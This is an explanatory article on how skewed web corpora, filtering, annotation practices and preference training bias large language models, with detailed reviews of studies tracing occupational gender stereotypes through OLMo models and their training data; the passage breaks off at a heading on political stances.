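# How skewed training data and labelling practices bias large language models, and how this affects their judgements of emotion

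## How data and labels reach a model's outputs

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, and then on example answers and judgements of answers until it works as an assistant. Some people supply far more of those texts and judgements than others, and the model's outputs tend to reflect this imbalance.

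A bias is a systematic difference between a model's outputs and a stated reference, so whether outputs count as biased depends on the reference chosen. If a model calls nurses "she" in nine stories out of ten, it has a large bias relative to an even split, but none relative to a country where nine in ten nurses are women.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training then uses preference labels, which are records of which of two answers a rater preferred. When someone uses the model, a decoding procedure turns its probabilities into words. Bias can enter at any of these stages, and a later stage can increase or reduce bias introduced earlier.

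### Why frequency becomes probability

During pretraining the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text and incurs a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty, the loss. Say that a corpus contains some phrase about a nurse ten times with a gendered pronoun after it, and that the pronoun is "she" eight times and "he" twice. If the model gives "she" the probability $p$ and "he" the rest, its average loss on the ten cases is

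$$L(p) = -0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln (1-p).$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $0.8/p = 0.2/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.8$. The loss there is about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.64 for a more lopsided prediction of 0.95. The loss is therefore lowest when $p$ matches the proportion in the corpus, so next-token training by itself does not push the model to even out the skew or exaggerate it.

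The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If $Q$ is the distribution in the corpus and $P$ the model's, the expected loss is $H(Q) + D_{KL}(Q \| P)$. The model cannot change the first term, the entropy of the text. The second measures the mismatch between $Q$ and $P$ and is zero only when they are equal. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, accordingly treat pretraining as estimating the corpus's conditional patterns, which relates it to older n-gram models that counted short word sequences. They cite earlier findings that neural models often capture such short-range counts, particularly early in training.

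In practice, a model's predictions only approximately match the frequencies in its training data. The model uses the same parameters for billions of contexts, so its predictions about nurses also depend on what it learned from sentences about doctors and secretaries, and ten occurrences among trillions of tokens have little effect on their own. The training frequencies, which count every repeat of a document, can also differ greatly from those on the web, because developers drop most documents and repeat some of the rest.

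### How a web corpus becomes uneven

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects and archives web pages. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had "always been biased towards English". In its July 2026 crawl, English was the main language of 40.6% of pages and Arabic of 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English accounts for 42.1% of pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, Chinese for 5.6% of pages but 14.3% of speakers, and Arabic for 0.7% of pages but 4.1% of speakers. German, like English, is over-represented, with 5.7% of pages and 1.6% of speakers.

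Writers of English are unevenly represented too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which was filtered from a single 2019 web crawl. Computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a rough guide to where writers live, since many sites use foreign data centres. English also supplies much of the text about places where people mainly speak another language. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), a regional audit of the open corpus FineWeb, found that the main non-English languages of the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa contribute at most 5% of those regions' documents.

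Language models now write some of the text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 AI-written or AI-edited text was 12.7 percentage points more common on English-only pages than on bilingual ones. Any habit of an existing model can therefore enter the next model's training data, especially in English.

Filtering then removes most of what the crawl collected. Few developers publish their filters, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, odd lengths and repetitive text, plus a classifier that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers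 and sampled from the resulting 480 bins at different rates. In one example, the sampling drops the bottom 40% of documents by quality and includes the top 5% seven times. Web pages make up 76.1% of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

"Quality" in such a pipeline means resemblance to examples that the developers picked. For Olmo 3, the good examples came from collections of chatbot conversations and instructions and from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from the forum Reddit. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary filtered web text. A page written like a helpful explanation therefore presumably scores higher than one written like talk between friends. To set the topic proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture, and chose the mixture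 with the best predicted results. This greatly increased the share of science and software text.

The best-known filter with uneven effects is an older and much cruder one, the blocklist used to build C4. C4's makers discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words originally compiled for search-engine autocompletion. Dodge and colleagues reconstructed what the filter removed and found that it discarded 42% of documents in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a rule-governed variety of English, and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed documents fell into largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine or law, and mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity.

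Later corpora mostly used trained classifiers instead of word lists, but filtering still favoured mainstream English over African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for AAVE, which they call African American Language. It appeared in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, but in only 0.007% in RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. The researchers also ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAVE and mainstream English texts, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAVE texts.

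The exact rates may be unreliable because both audits identified AAVE with the same classifier, which was trained on tweets. When three native speakers checked C4 documents that the classifier had flagged, they found AAVE features in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Part of the gap between dialects may therefore reflect junk pages that a reasonable filter would remove. Still, both audits found a gap in the same direction, and the human check suggests that genuine AAVE may be even scarcer than the counts imply.

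Filters also differ greatly in how much they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that one word list removed 1% to 4.2% of the mentions of named people, places and organisations, while classifiers that kept only pages similar to "high-quality" documents removed 11.2% to 44.6% of content. Those classifiers still left most of the toxic text in place. Filters can raise or lower a measured bias, so stricter filtering does not necessarily reduce it.

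### Example answers and preference labels

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, on far less text. Its data can be skewed by the choice of questions and by the style and opinions of whoever wrote the answers. The answers are often written by another model, and the model trained on them can pick up that model's habits. The SFT data for Olmo 3, for example, includes synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning.

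The distinction between base models and assistants has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues add a "midtraining" stage before post-training, and instructions and reasoning traces make up roughly 14% of its 100 billion tokens. The resulting base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, so a bias it shows need not come from the open web.

A skew towards American English appears in pretraining data, post-training data and model outputs. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora and 21 public post-training datasets. American forms are more common in all 27. In C4, American spellings account for 75% of the pair frequencies. The American share is 76% in the main group of SFT datasets and 81% in the data for preference training, reward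 models and safety. Models then default to American forms when a prompt does not specify a variety, and asking for British English reduces this tendency but does not reliably remove it.

Preference labels work differently, because the aim is no longer to copy text. In the standard method developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

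$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If 7 raters in 10 prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it near its starting point $\pi_0$. In theory, the trained model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) has the same theoretical end point, but it trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model.

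Under this formula, a tilt in the data can become larger in the model's outputs, an effect called amplification. If two answers start out equally probable and 70% of raters favour one, the favoured answer ends up with 84% of the probability when $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training usually stops well short of this theoretical end point, so these figures show the direction of the effect and are not estimates of its size.

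### Whose judgement becomes the label

An annotator is a person or model that assigns labels to data. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) counts annotators' beliefs and stereotypes among the main sources of bias, both in example answers and in human feedback. The design of the task also matters, which is easiest to see with affect judgements. These are judgements of the emotion, sentiment or emotional intensity that a text expresses or a person feels. Some use named categories such as anger or joy, while others rate valence (how positive or negative a word, text or feeling is) on a numerical scale.

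The instructions given to annotators can change how they label a text. A sarcastic message may get opposite labels depending on whether they are asked "What does the writer feel?" or "How would this make you feel?" Forcing annotators to choose from fixed categories can also change the label. If the only options are anger, joy, fear and sadness, an annotator will probably label mock outrage between friends as anger.

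Majority voting discards disagreement between annotators. Suppose seven of ten annotators see anger in a message and three see none. The dataset records only "anger", and a model fitted to that label has its lowest loss when it gives anger a probability of 1. If the dataset had kept all ten labels, the loss would be lowest at 0.7, the share of annotators who saw anger. Little is lost if the other three misread the text. But they may be the only ones who speak the writer's dialect, in which case voting removes the better-informed reading from this message and every similar one.

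Recruiting annotators from the relevant group helps, but they can still disagree with one another. The three annotators in the study by Deas and colleagues were native speakers of AAVE with some training in linguistics. They agreed well on whether a text contained AAVE features, with a kappa of 0.75 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance). But kappa was only 0.19 for whether a text was appropriate for a model to generate, and slightly below zero for whether it reinforced stereotypes, so a single label for either of those questions would be close to arbitrary.

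Companies can also get preference labels from users instead of annotators, by treating a thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts as a label. This feedback is cheap and plentiful, but it comes only from the users who choose to give it, and it reflects what pleased them at that moment, which may not be what was accurate or useful.

### Decoding

For each possible next token $i$ the finished model computes a score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Something must then pick a token. The common procedures are these:

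- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, $\arg\max_i p_i$.
- Sampling with temperature $T$ draws a token at random after rescaling the scores, $p_i^{(T)} = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, so that a $T$ below 1 favours likely tokens and a $T$ above 1 flattens the differences.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the set $K$ of the $k$ most probable tokens, with $p'_i = p_i / \sum_{j \in K} p_j$ inside the set and zero outside.
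- Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set $S$ of most probable tokens that satisfies $\sum_{j \in S} p_j \geq p$, so the set grows when the model is unsure and shrinks when it is confident.

Plain sampling at $T = 1$ preserves the model's probabilities. The other settings generally change them, and the skew they add or remove is decoding bias. For example, if the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8, greedy decoding would choose "she" every time.

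### Evidence that ties an output to a source

Finding skew in both a training corpus and a model's outputs is not enough to show that one caused the other. Researchers have four main ways to link the two, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

The weakest evidence comes from matching counts in the data to outputs. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on another model trained on C4. Each question made it choose between two ethnicities, and it tended to link "Jewish" with positive statements and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The match is suggestive, but the researchers looked at this pair because it had already stood out in the model's answers, and UnifiedQA had further training after C4. They say they have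 not shown a causal link. The findings on American English also rest on this kind of match, although agreement across so many datasets makes coincidence less likely.

Comparing checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intermediate points in training, can help show when a bias appeared. Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints for every stage, along with the training data. If a bias is absent from the base model but present after SFT, SFT probably contributed to it. However, SFT may only have exposed an association learned in pretraining. Each stage also changes many things at once, so these comparisons identify a stage more readily than a dataset.

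Researchers can study the mechanism more directly by auditing the reward signal. They give a reward model pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as length or dialect, and compare the scores. If one kind of answer consistently scores higher, training on those scores would push the language model towards it. The audit doesn't measure how far the language model actually moved, which also depends on the penalty $\beta$ and on whether the model ever produced such answers for the training to reinforce.

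The strongest evidence comes from retraining models with only the data changed. Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in one web corpus by how closely their word frequencies matched seven benchmark tests, then kept the top 20, 40, 60 or 80% or the whole corpus. They trained three 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch on each version, using 70 billion tokens per model. Accuracy on the seven tests rose with each smaller, better-matched selection. Four other tests showed no such trend, which suggests that the selected documents were not simply better in general. The experiment measured test accuracy, not social bias, but the same design would work for either. Kim and colleagues call the result of a companion experiment with four different corpora associational, because those corpora also differ in genre and curation.

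Retraining a large model to test the effect of changing its data is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates. Pretraining and its extensions took 47 of those days. Researchers who run such experiments therefore mostly use much smaller models, or repeat only a cheaper late stage such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then need separate evidence that results from a small model hold for a large one.

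## Stereotypes about occupations and groups, traced through open corpora

Gender bias about occupations is relatively easy to trace to its source because pronouns are easy to count, labour statistics give a real-world reference, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes its models together with their training data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses these releases to compare the people described in a pretraining corpus with those described in text generated by three models. The corpus was Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens of mostly English text. The base model, OLMo 7B, was trained on 2.46 trillion of those tokens. The other two models were tuned versions of it. OLMo 7B SFT had supervised fine-tuning, and OLMo 7B Instruct had both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

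### Counting women and men in Dolma

The researchers chose 220 occupations, from accountant to zoologist, that they could match to categories of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For each one they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it, split them into sentences, and looked for sentences with both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she", "his" or "father". The co-occurrence score of occupation $o$ with gender $g$ is a count of those words:

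$$C^o(g) = \sum_{w \in A_g} \sum_{y} C(w, y)\, \mathbb{1}[C(o, y) > 0].$$

Here $A_g$ is the list of words for that gender and $C(w, y)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in text $y$. The last factor is 1 if the text mentions the occupation and 0 if it does not. Dividing each gender's score by the sum of the two gives its share, $P^o(g)$. The total variation distance then measures how far the shares are from a reference:

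$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{g} \left| P^o(g) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(g) \right|.$$

With an even split as the reference, this is the distance of women's share from 0.5. Homemaker had the highest share of women in the sample, at 84.8%, so its distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.848 - 0.5| + |0.152 - 0.5|) = 0.348$, out of a possible 0.5.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma, and most of the 220 had a smaller share of women in the corpus than in the US workforce. Wikipedia's biographies show a similar imbalance, with Thaler and colleagues citing a count in which fewer than 18% were about women.

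A sector with a low score can still contain strongly gendered occupations. The overall score is defined as the mean distance across the 220 occupations, and for Dolma it is 0.25, but the 22 sector scores in the same table average only 0.20. The likely reason is that each sector score pools the occupations first, so male-leaning and female-leaning ones cancel. The cleaning sector, for instance, scores 0.02, although one of its four occupations, homemaker, has a distance of 0.348. If the sector score were the mean of the four distances, homemaker alone would bring it to at least 0.087.

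### From the corpus to generated text

To see what the models had learned, Thaler and colleagues wrote 23 prompts. Thirteen were neutral ("On a typical day, the [occupation] ..."), five described a capable worker and five described a poor one. Using 220 occupations, four decoding settings and 50 responses each, they generated 1,012,000 texts per model and just over 3 million in total. They counted a text as female if it contained female words and no male ones, and as male if it contained male words and no female ones. They discarded texts with both kinds of word or neither.

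They then compared women's share of the generated texts about each occupation, $GP_o$, with women's share in the Dolma sample, $TS_o$, and averaged the differences:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|} \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} (GP_o - TS_o).$$

For example, if a model made 90% of its homemakers women, homemaker would contribute +5.2 percentage points. This is an amplification formula, but its sign only shows whether women became more or less common. A higher share of women moves homemakers further from an even split but brings mechanics closer to one.

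For the base model, the average was −8.5 points. Nearly all the occupations already leaned male in the corpus, so this mostly increased the existing skew. The mean distance from an even split rose from 0.25 to 0.35. Women's share in the outputs correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, whatever the prompt. Prompt type and decoding settings together explained less than 3% of the variance in each of the three models.

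I would be more confident in the correlation than in the amplification, were the two sides of the comparison not counted differently.

The corpus score counts every gendered word, while the rule that discards mixed texts applies, as the paper describes it, only to the generated ones. Discarding mixed texts makes a majority look larger. Suppose that 30% of gendered words were female and each text contained two, drawn independently. Then 9% of texts would be all female and 49% all male, and women's share of the remaining texts would be 16%. The true effect must be much smaller, because gendered words in a real text mostly refer to the same person and so agree, but the drop to explain is only 8.5 points.

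### More women, but in the same jobs

The two tuned models moved in the opposite direction. The table gives the change in women's share from Dolma to the outputs, in percentage points, for six of the 22 sectors.

| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
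| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average over occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

OLMo 7B Instruct wrote about women more than half the time in most occupations. The share of women rose sharply among scientists and engineers but changed little among builders and repairers, so the stereotype of "men's jobs" partly remained.

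Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the SFT data, the Tulu 2 mixture. Its gendered associations were 61% male and 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma. The researchers suggest that this balance may have raised the share of women in the model's outputs. The sector figures fit that idea poorly. Computing and mathematics was 72% male in the SFT data, but the SFT model's outputs for that sector were within 0.01 of an even split. Installation and repair was the only sector where the SFT model wrote about women less often than Dolma does, even though it was 52% female in the SFT data.

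The preference data is a more plausible cause of the further rise in OLMo 7B Instruct. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for DPO, the gender imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. DPO makes a model favour whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, which here includes a somewhat higher share of women. However, nobody tested this by retraining the model on balanced preference pairs, so the link is inferred from the counts. The prompts also differed, which may account for some of the shift. The base model continued fragments such as "The [occupation] works", while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]".

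A newer model shows the same rise. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. They used a classifier to infer the gender from each story, because pronoun counts fail on first-person stories. Relative to the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. If half the characters in an occupation were women in the base model's stories, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise that share to 76%.

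The SFT data again does not explain the size of the change. It contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male. However, Olmo 3 had a different starting point from OLMo 7B. In a wider check of 84 occupations, its base model already overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics in nearly all of them. One possible reason is that Olmo 3 is trained on assistant-like text before post-training begins, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test this.

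Stating the gender in the prompt did not lead to equal treatment of men and women either. After each of the three post-training stages, the content of stories about men was more varied than in the base model, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after SFT and was not statistically significant after the later stages.

### When a model acquires its stereotypes

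Studies of finished models cannot show when a stereotype appeared. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, therefore examined more than 780 checkpoints from several model families, including OLMo 2 in three sizes and Pythia, an older family built for research on training. They mainly used two sets of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One sentence in a pair expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it, as in "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, after an adjustment for length:

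$$\text{Bias score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\ell(s_i) > \ell(a_i)], \qquad \ell(x) = \frac{\log P(x)}{b(x)}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the stereotyped sentence of pair $i$, $a_i$ is the one that contradicts it, and $b(x)$ is the length of sentence $x$ in bytes.

In OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 54.9% after 10,000 steps, 58.1% after 130,000, and 59.7% at the end of pretraining, at 1.9 million steps. Yahia and colleagues say the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, though most of the rise came within the first 0.5%.

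These scores are usually compared with 50%, but the untrained model shows that 50% is not always neutral. On the pairs about religion, it chose the stereotyped sentence only 20.7% of the time. It had not yet been trained on any text, so its choices must have come from features of the sentences such as their length or wording. By the end of pretraining, the religion score was 43.2%. Compared with 50%, this suggests that the model leans against religious stereotypes, yet training had more than doubled how often it chose them. Changes in the score during training are therefore easier to interpret than the score at any one point.

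To connect these preferences to the corpus, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. For a group word $u$ and a descriptive word $v$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u, v) = \log_2 \frac{M\,(n_{uv} + 1)}{(n_u + 1)(n_v + 1)}.$$

$M$ is the number of words in the corpus sample, $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the counts of $u$ and $v$, and $n_{uv}$ is the number of times $u$ occurs within 40 words of $v$. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. For each test pair, they subtracted the anti-stereotyped word's PMI from the stereotyped word's. If "lazy" were twice as common as "diligent" in the corpus but six times as common near "Italy", the difference would be about $\log_2 3$, or 1.6.

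Yahia and colleagues then tested whether the pairs with a larger difference were also the ones where the model preferred the stereotype. They used a rank correlation that controls for word frequency and sentence length, since models can assign high probability to frequent words and short sentences for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. The correlation was absent before training, but positive and significant from step 2,000 onwards for both OLMo 2 and Pythia on both tests. Post-training largely preserved it.

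This is stronger evidence than a match between overall totals, because it compares individual pairs and appears as training proceeds. It still cannot isolate the cause, because any pattern in language that models learn early would follow a similar curve. The model learns to predict ordinary text in the same early steps, and across the pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with a measure of that general skill.

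### Changing the data recipe

Retraining a model on different data gives more direct evidence, but interpreting the results requires knowing how much scores vary by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Scores for individual bias types varied much more. The physical appearance scores spanned 19.4 points, although this is a difference of only 14 pairs because the category has just 72.

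To test the effect of training data, the researchers used 25 models of about a billion parameters from DataDecide, a project that trains models with the same architecture on different data recipes, for 100 billion tokens each. Some recipes used different corpora, while others left out particular sources, mixed two corpora or applied filters. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%, so no recipe brought either score down to 50%.

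The results for filters show why general advice is hard to give. In the table, "quality" and "educational" refer to two classifiers that score documents, and the percentage is the share of top-scoring documents the filter keeps.

| Training data | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon plus Common Crawl | 56.05 | 61.68 |
| Same, quality filter, top 10% | 59.75 | 63.68 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 | 61.92 |
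| Same, quality filter, top 10% | 57.30 | 62.92 |
| Same, educational filter, top 10% | 55.40 | 60.30 |
| Same, educational filter, top 3% | 52.00 | 59.97 |

The same quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points in one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points in the other. If scores vary between seeds as much as they did in Pythia, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the fall could easily be chance, while the rise is less likely to be. With this filter, StereoSet scores rose in both corpora. The strict educational filter had the clearest effect, cutting the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, though it cut the StereoSet score by only about 2.

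A filter can remove stereotyped statements about a group along with most of what the group's members wrote, so a lower score from such a filter does not necessarily mean a fairer corpus. Deas and colleagues found almost no AAVE in FineWeb-Edu, which also keeps only educational text.

Removing or mixing sources had equally irregular effects. Leaving Reddit out of Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. A mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus alone. A developer who chose training data by its score on one test could easily make another kind of bias worse.

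### Swapping activations between base and tuned models

Post-training hardly changed the bias scores. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.7% on CrowS-Pairs both at the end of pretraining and after post-training. To test whether the internal basis of the preference had also stayed the same, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. This technique copies activations, the numbers a model's layers compute for each token, from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes.

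They first measured the preference as the average difference in log-probability per token between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, or LPD. Then they ran each sentence three times. The clean run was normal. The corrupted run added random noise to the model's input for the group word, such as "Italy". The patched run kept the noise but restored the clean activation at one token and one layer. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that the restored activation brings back:

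$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{LPD^{\text{restored}} - LPD^{\text{corrupted}}}{LPD^{\text{clean}} - LPD^{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, noise reduced the LPD from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer recovered 70% of that drop (an NIE of 0.70), bringing the LPD back up to about 0.212.

Next, the researchers restored activations from the other version of the model, putting the base model's into the assistant and the assistant's into the base model. At the group word in the first layer, this changed the NIE by at most 0.024 compared with using the model's own activation, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The pattern across the other layers was also similar, and the same held for small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Post-training did change the strength of the preferences somewhat. The LPD for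 stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

The assistant therefore seems to use much the same internal representation of these stereotypes as its base model. This is not very surprising, because post-training changed the parameters very little. Corresponding weight matrices in the two versions of OLMo 2 1B had a median cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The corrupted run also raises a question about the test, because 60% of the measured gender preference remained with noise on the group word. Some of that may be because the noise did not erase the word completely, but some probably reflects a preference for one descriptive word over the other regardless of whom it describes.

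### Why the two studies disagree about post-training

Thaler and colleagues found that tuning raised women's share of generated texts well above their share in Dolma, while Yahia and colleagues found that it left stereotypes almost unchanged. These results are compatible because the first study counts the people a model writes about, and the second compares the probabilities a model assigns to two given sentences.

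Suppose that a base model writes 80% of nurses and 10% of mechanics as women, and that post-training multiplies the odds of a woman by 3.14, as in the stories by Olmo 3. The shares of women rise to 93% and 26%. Counting women would show a large change, but the odds that a nurse is a woman are still 36 times the odds that a mechanic is. Thaler and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the sectors they studied, where women became more common overall but men's jobs stayed comparatively male.

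A paired-sentence test can miss the overall increase. In a pair like the one about Italy, both sentences mention the same group, so the model's overall likelihood of mentioning that group cancels out. The test sentences are also plain statements, whereas post-training mostly teaches a model how to answer requests. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of the three teams ran both kinds of measurement on the same checkpoints. It suggests that Yahia and colleagues go too far in concluding that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Post-training can clearly change who appears in a model's answers, even if the underlying associations persist.

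Bai, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between commercial models' direct answers and their associations in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, published in the journal PNAS. In December 2023 they gave GPT-4 questions from BBQ, a test in which a stereotype can lead a model to guess which of two people did something. GPT-4 chose "can't answer" 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of bias. They also had models attach one of two group labels, such as a male or female name, to each word in a list. On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias and +1 a completely stereotyped pairing, GPT-4 scored 0.76 for linking men with careers and women with home, and 0.68 for linking men with science.

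The career result stayed strong when the test was reworded, with GPT-4 scoring 0.55 in a pilot and about 0.9 in two reworded versions. Other results were less consistent. For stereotypes about Arabs and Muslims, the score was 0.56 in the pilot, −1 in the larger replication and between 0.1 and 0.2 in the reworded versions. The study therefore gives good evidence that a model can avoid stereotypes in direct answers and still make gendered associations, but its estimates of the size of the bias are not reliable for every group. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can trace these associations to a corpus as Thaler and colleagues did for Dolma.

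### Balancing gendered sentences before training

If skewed co-occurrence in the corpus causes these stereotypes, removing the skew before training should weaken them. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery tested this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), using BabyLMs, small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. One training run took around 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a widely used model from 2018. The corpus had the familiar imbalance, with male terms making up 2.07% of the words and female terms 1.03%.

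Their main intervention was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contains a gendered term. For example, a sentence about a nurse and "her" patients is repeated with "his" patients. If the word swaps are perfect, this balances the co-occurrence scores exactly. An occupation that occurs with 848 female and 152 male words ends up with 1,000 of each, and its total variation distance from an even split falls from 0.348 to zero.

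The copies made the corpus about 59% larger, which could itself affect the model. The researchers therefore trained a control model on the original corpus with the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences added. They measured bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. In the original model, bias appeared early in training, as in OLMo 2. Balancing the corpus clearly curbed its growth, and the results were consistent across four random seeds. The control lost as much language ability as the balanced model, but its bias fell only slightly. This makes it unlikely that the balanced model was less biased merely because it was trained on more repetition or had learned less.

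Toxic content in the corpus mattered as well as gender balance. Deleting all sentences that a classifier had marked as toxic or hateful reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences had less effect. Having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's biases into the corpus.

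These experiments come closer to showing cause and effect than any comparison of counts, but only for small models. The BabyLMs used here fill in missing words, as BERT does, and are too weak for tests that involve writing about people. The experiments show that balancing a corpus can reduce a model's preference for stereotyped sentences, but not whether it would change the share of women in a large assistant's stories. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, then checking them on larger models.

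## Political stances in training documents and in model answers

Political bias is hard to define because there is no obvious reference for opinions on migration or taxes, as labour statistics are for the share of women among the nurses in a model's answers. Even so, many studies agree that large commercial models tend to give left-leaning answers. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the origin of this lean in the training documents. Their first version covered OLMo 2. A 2026 revision covers its successor, Olmo 3, along with Falcon 2 and Pythia, two models with largely separate pretraining corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile.

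### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

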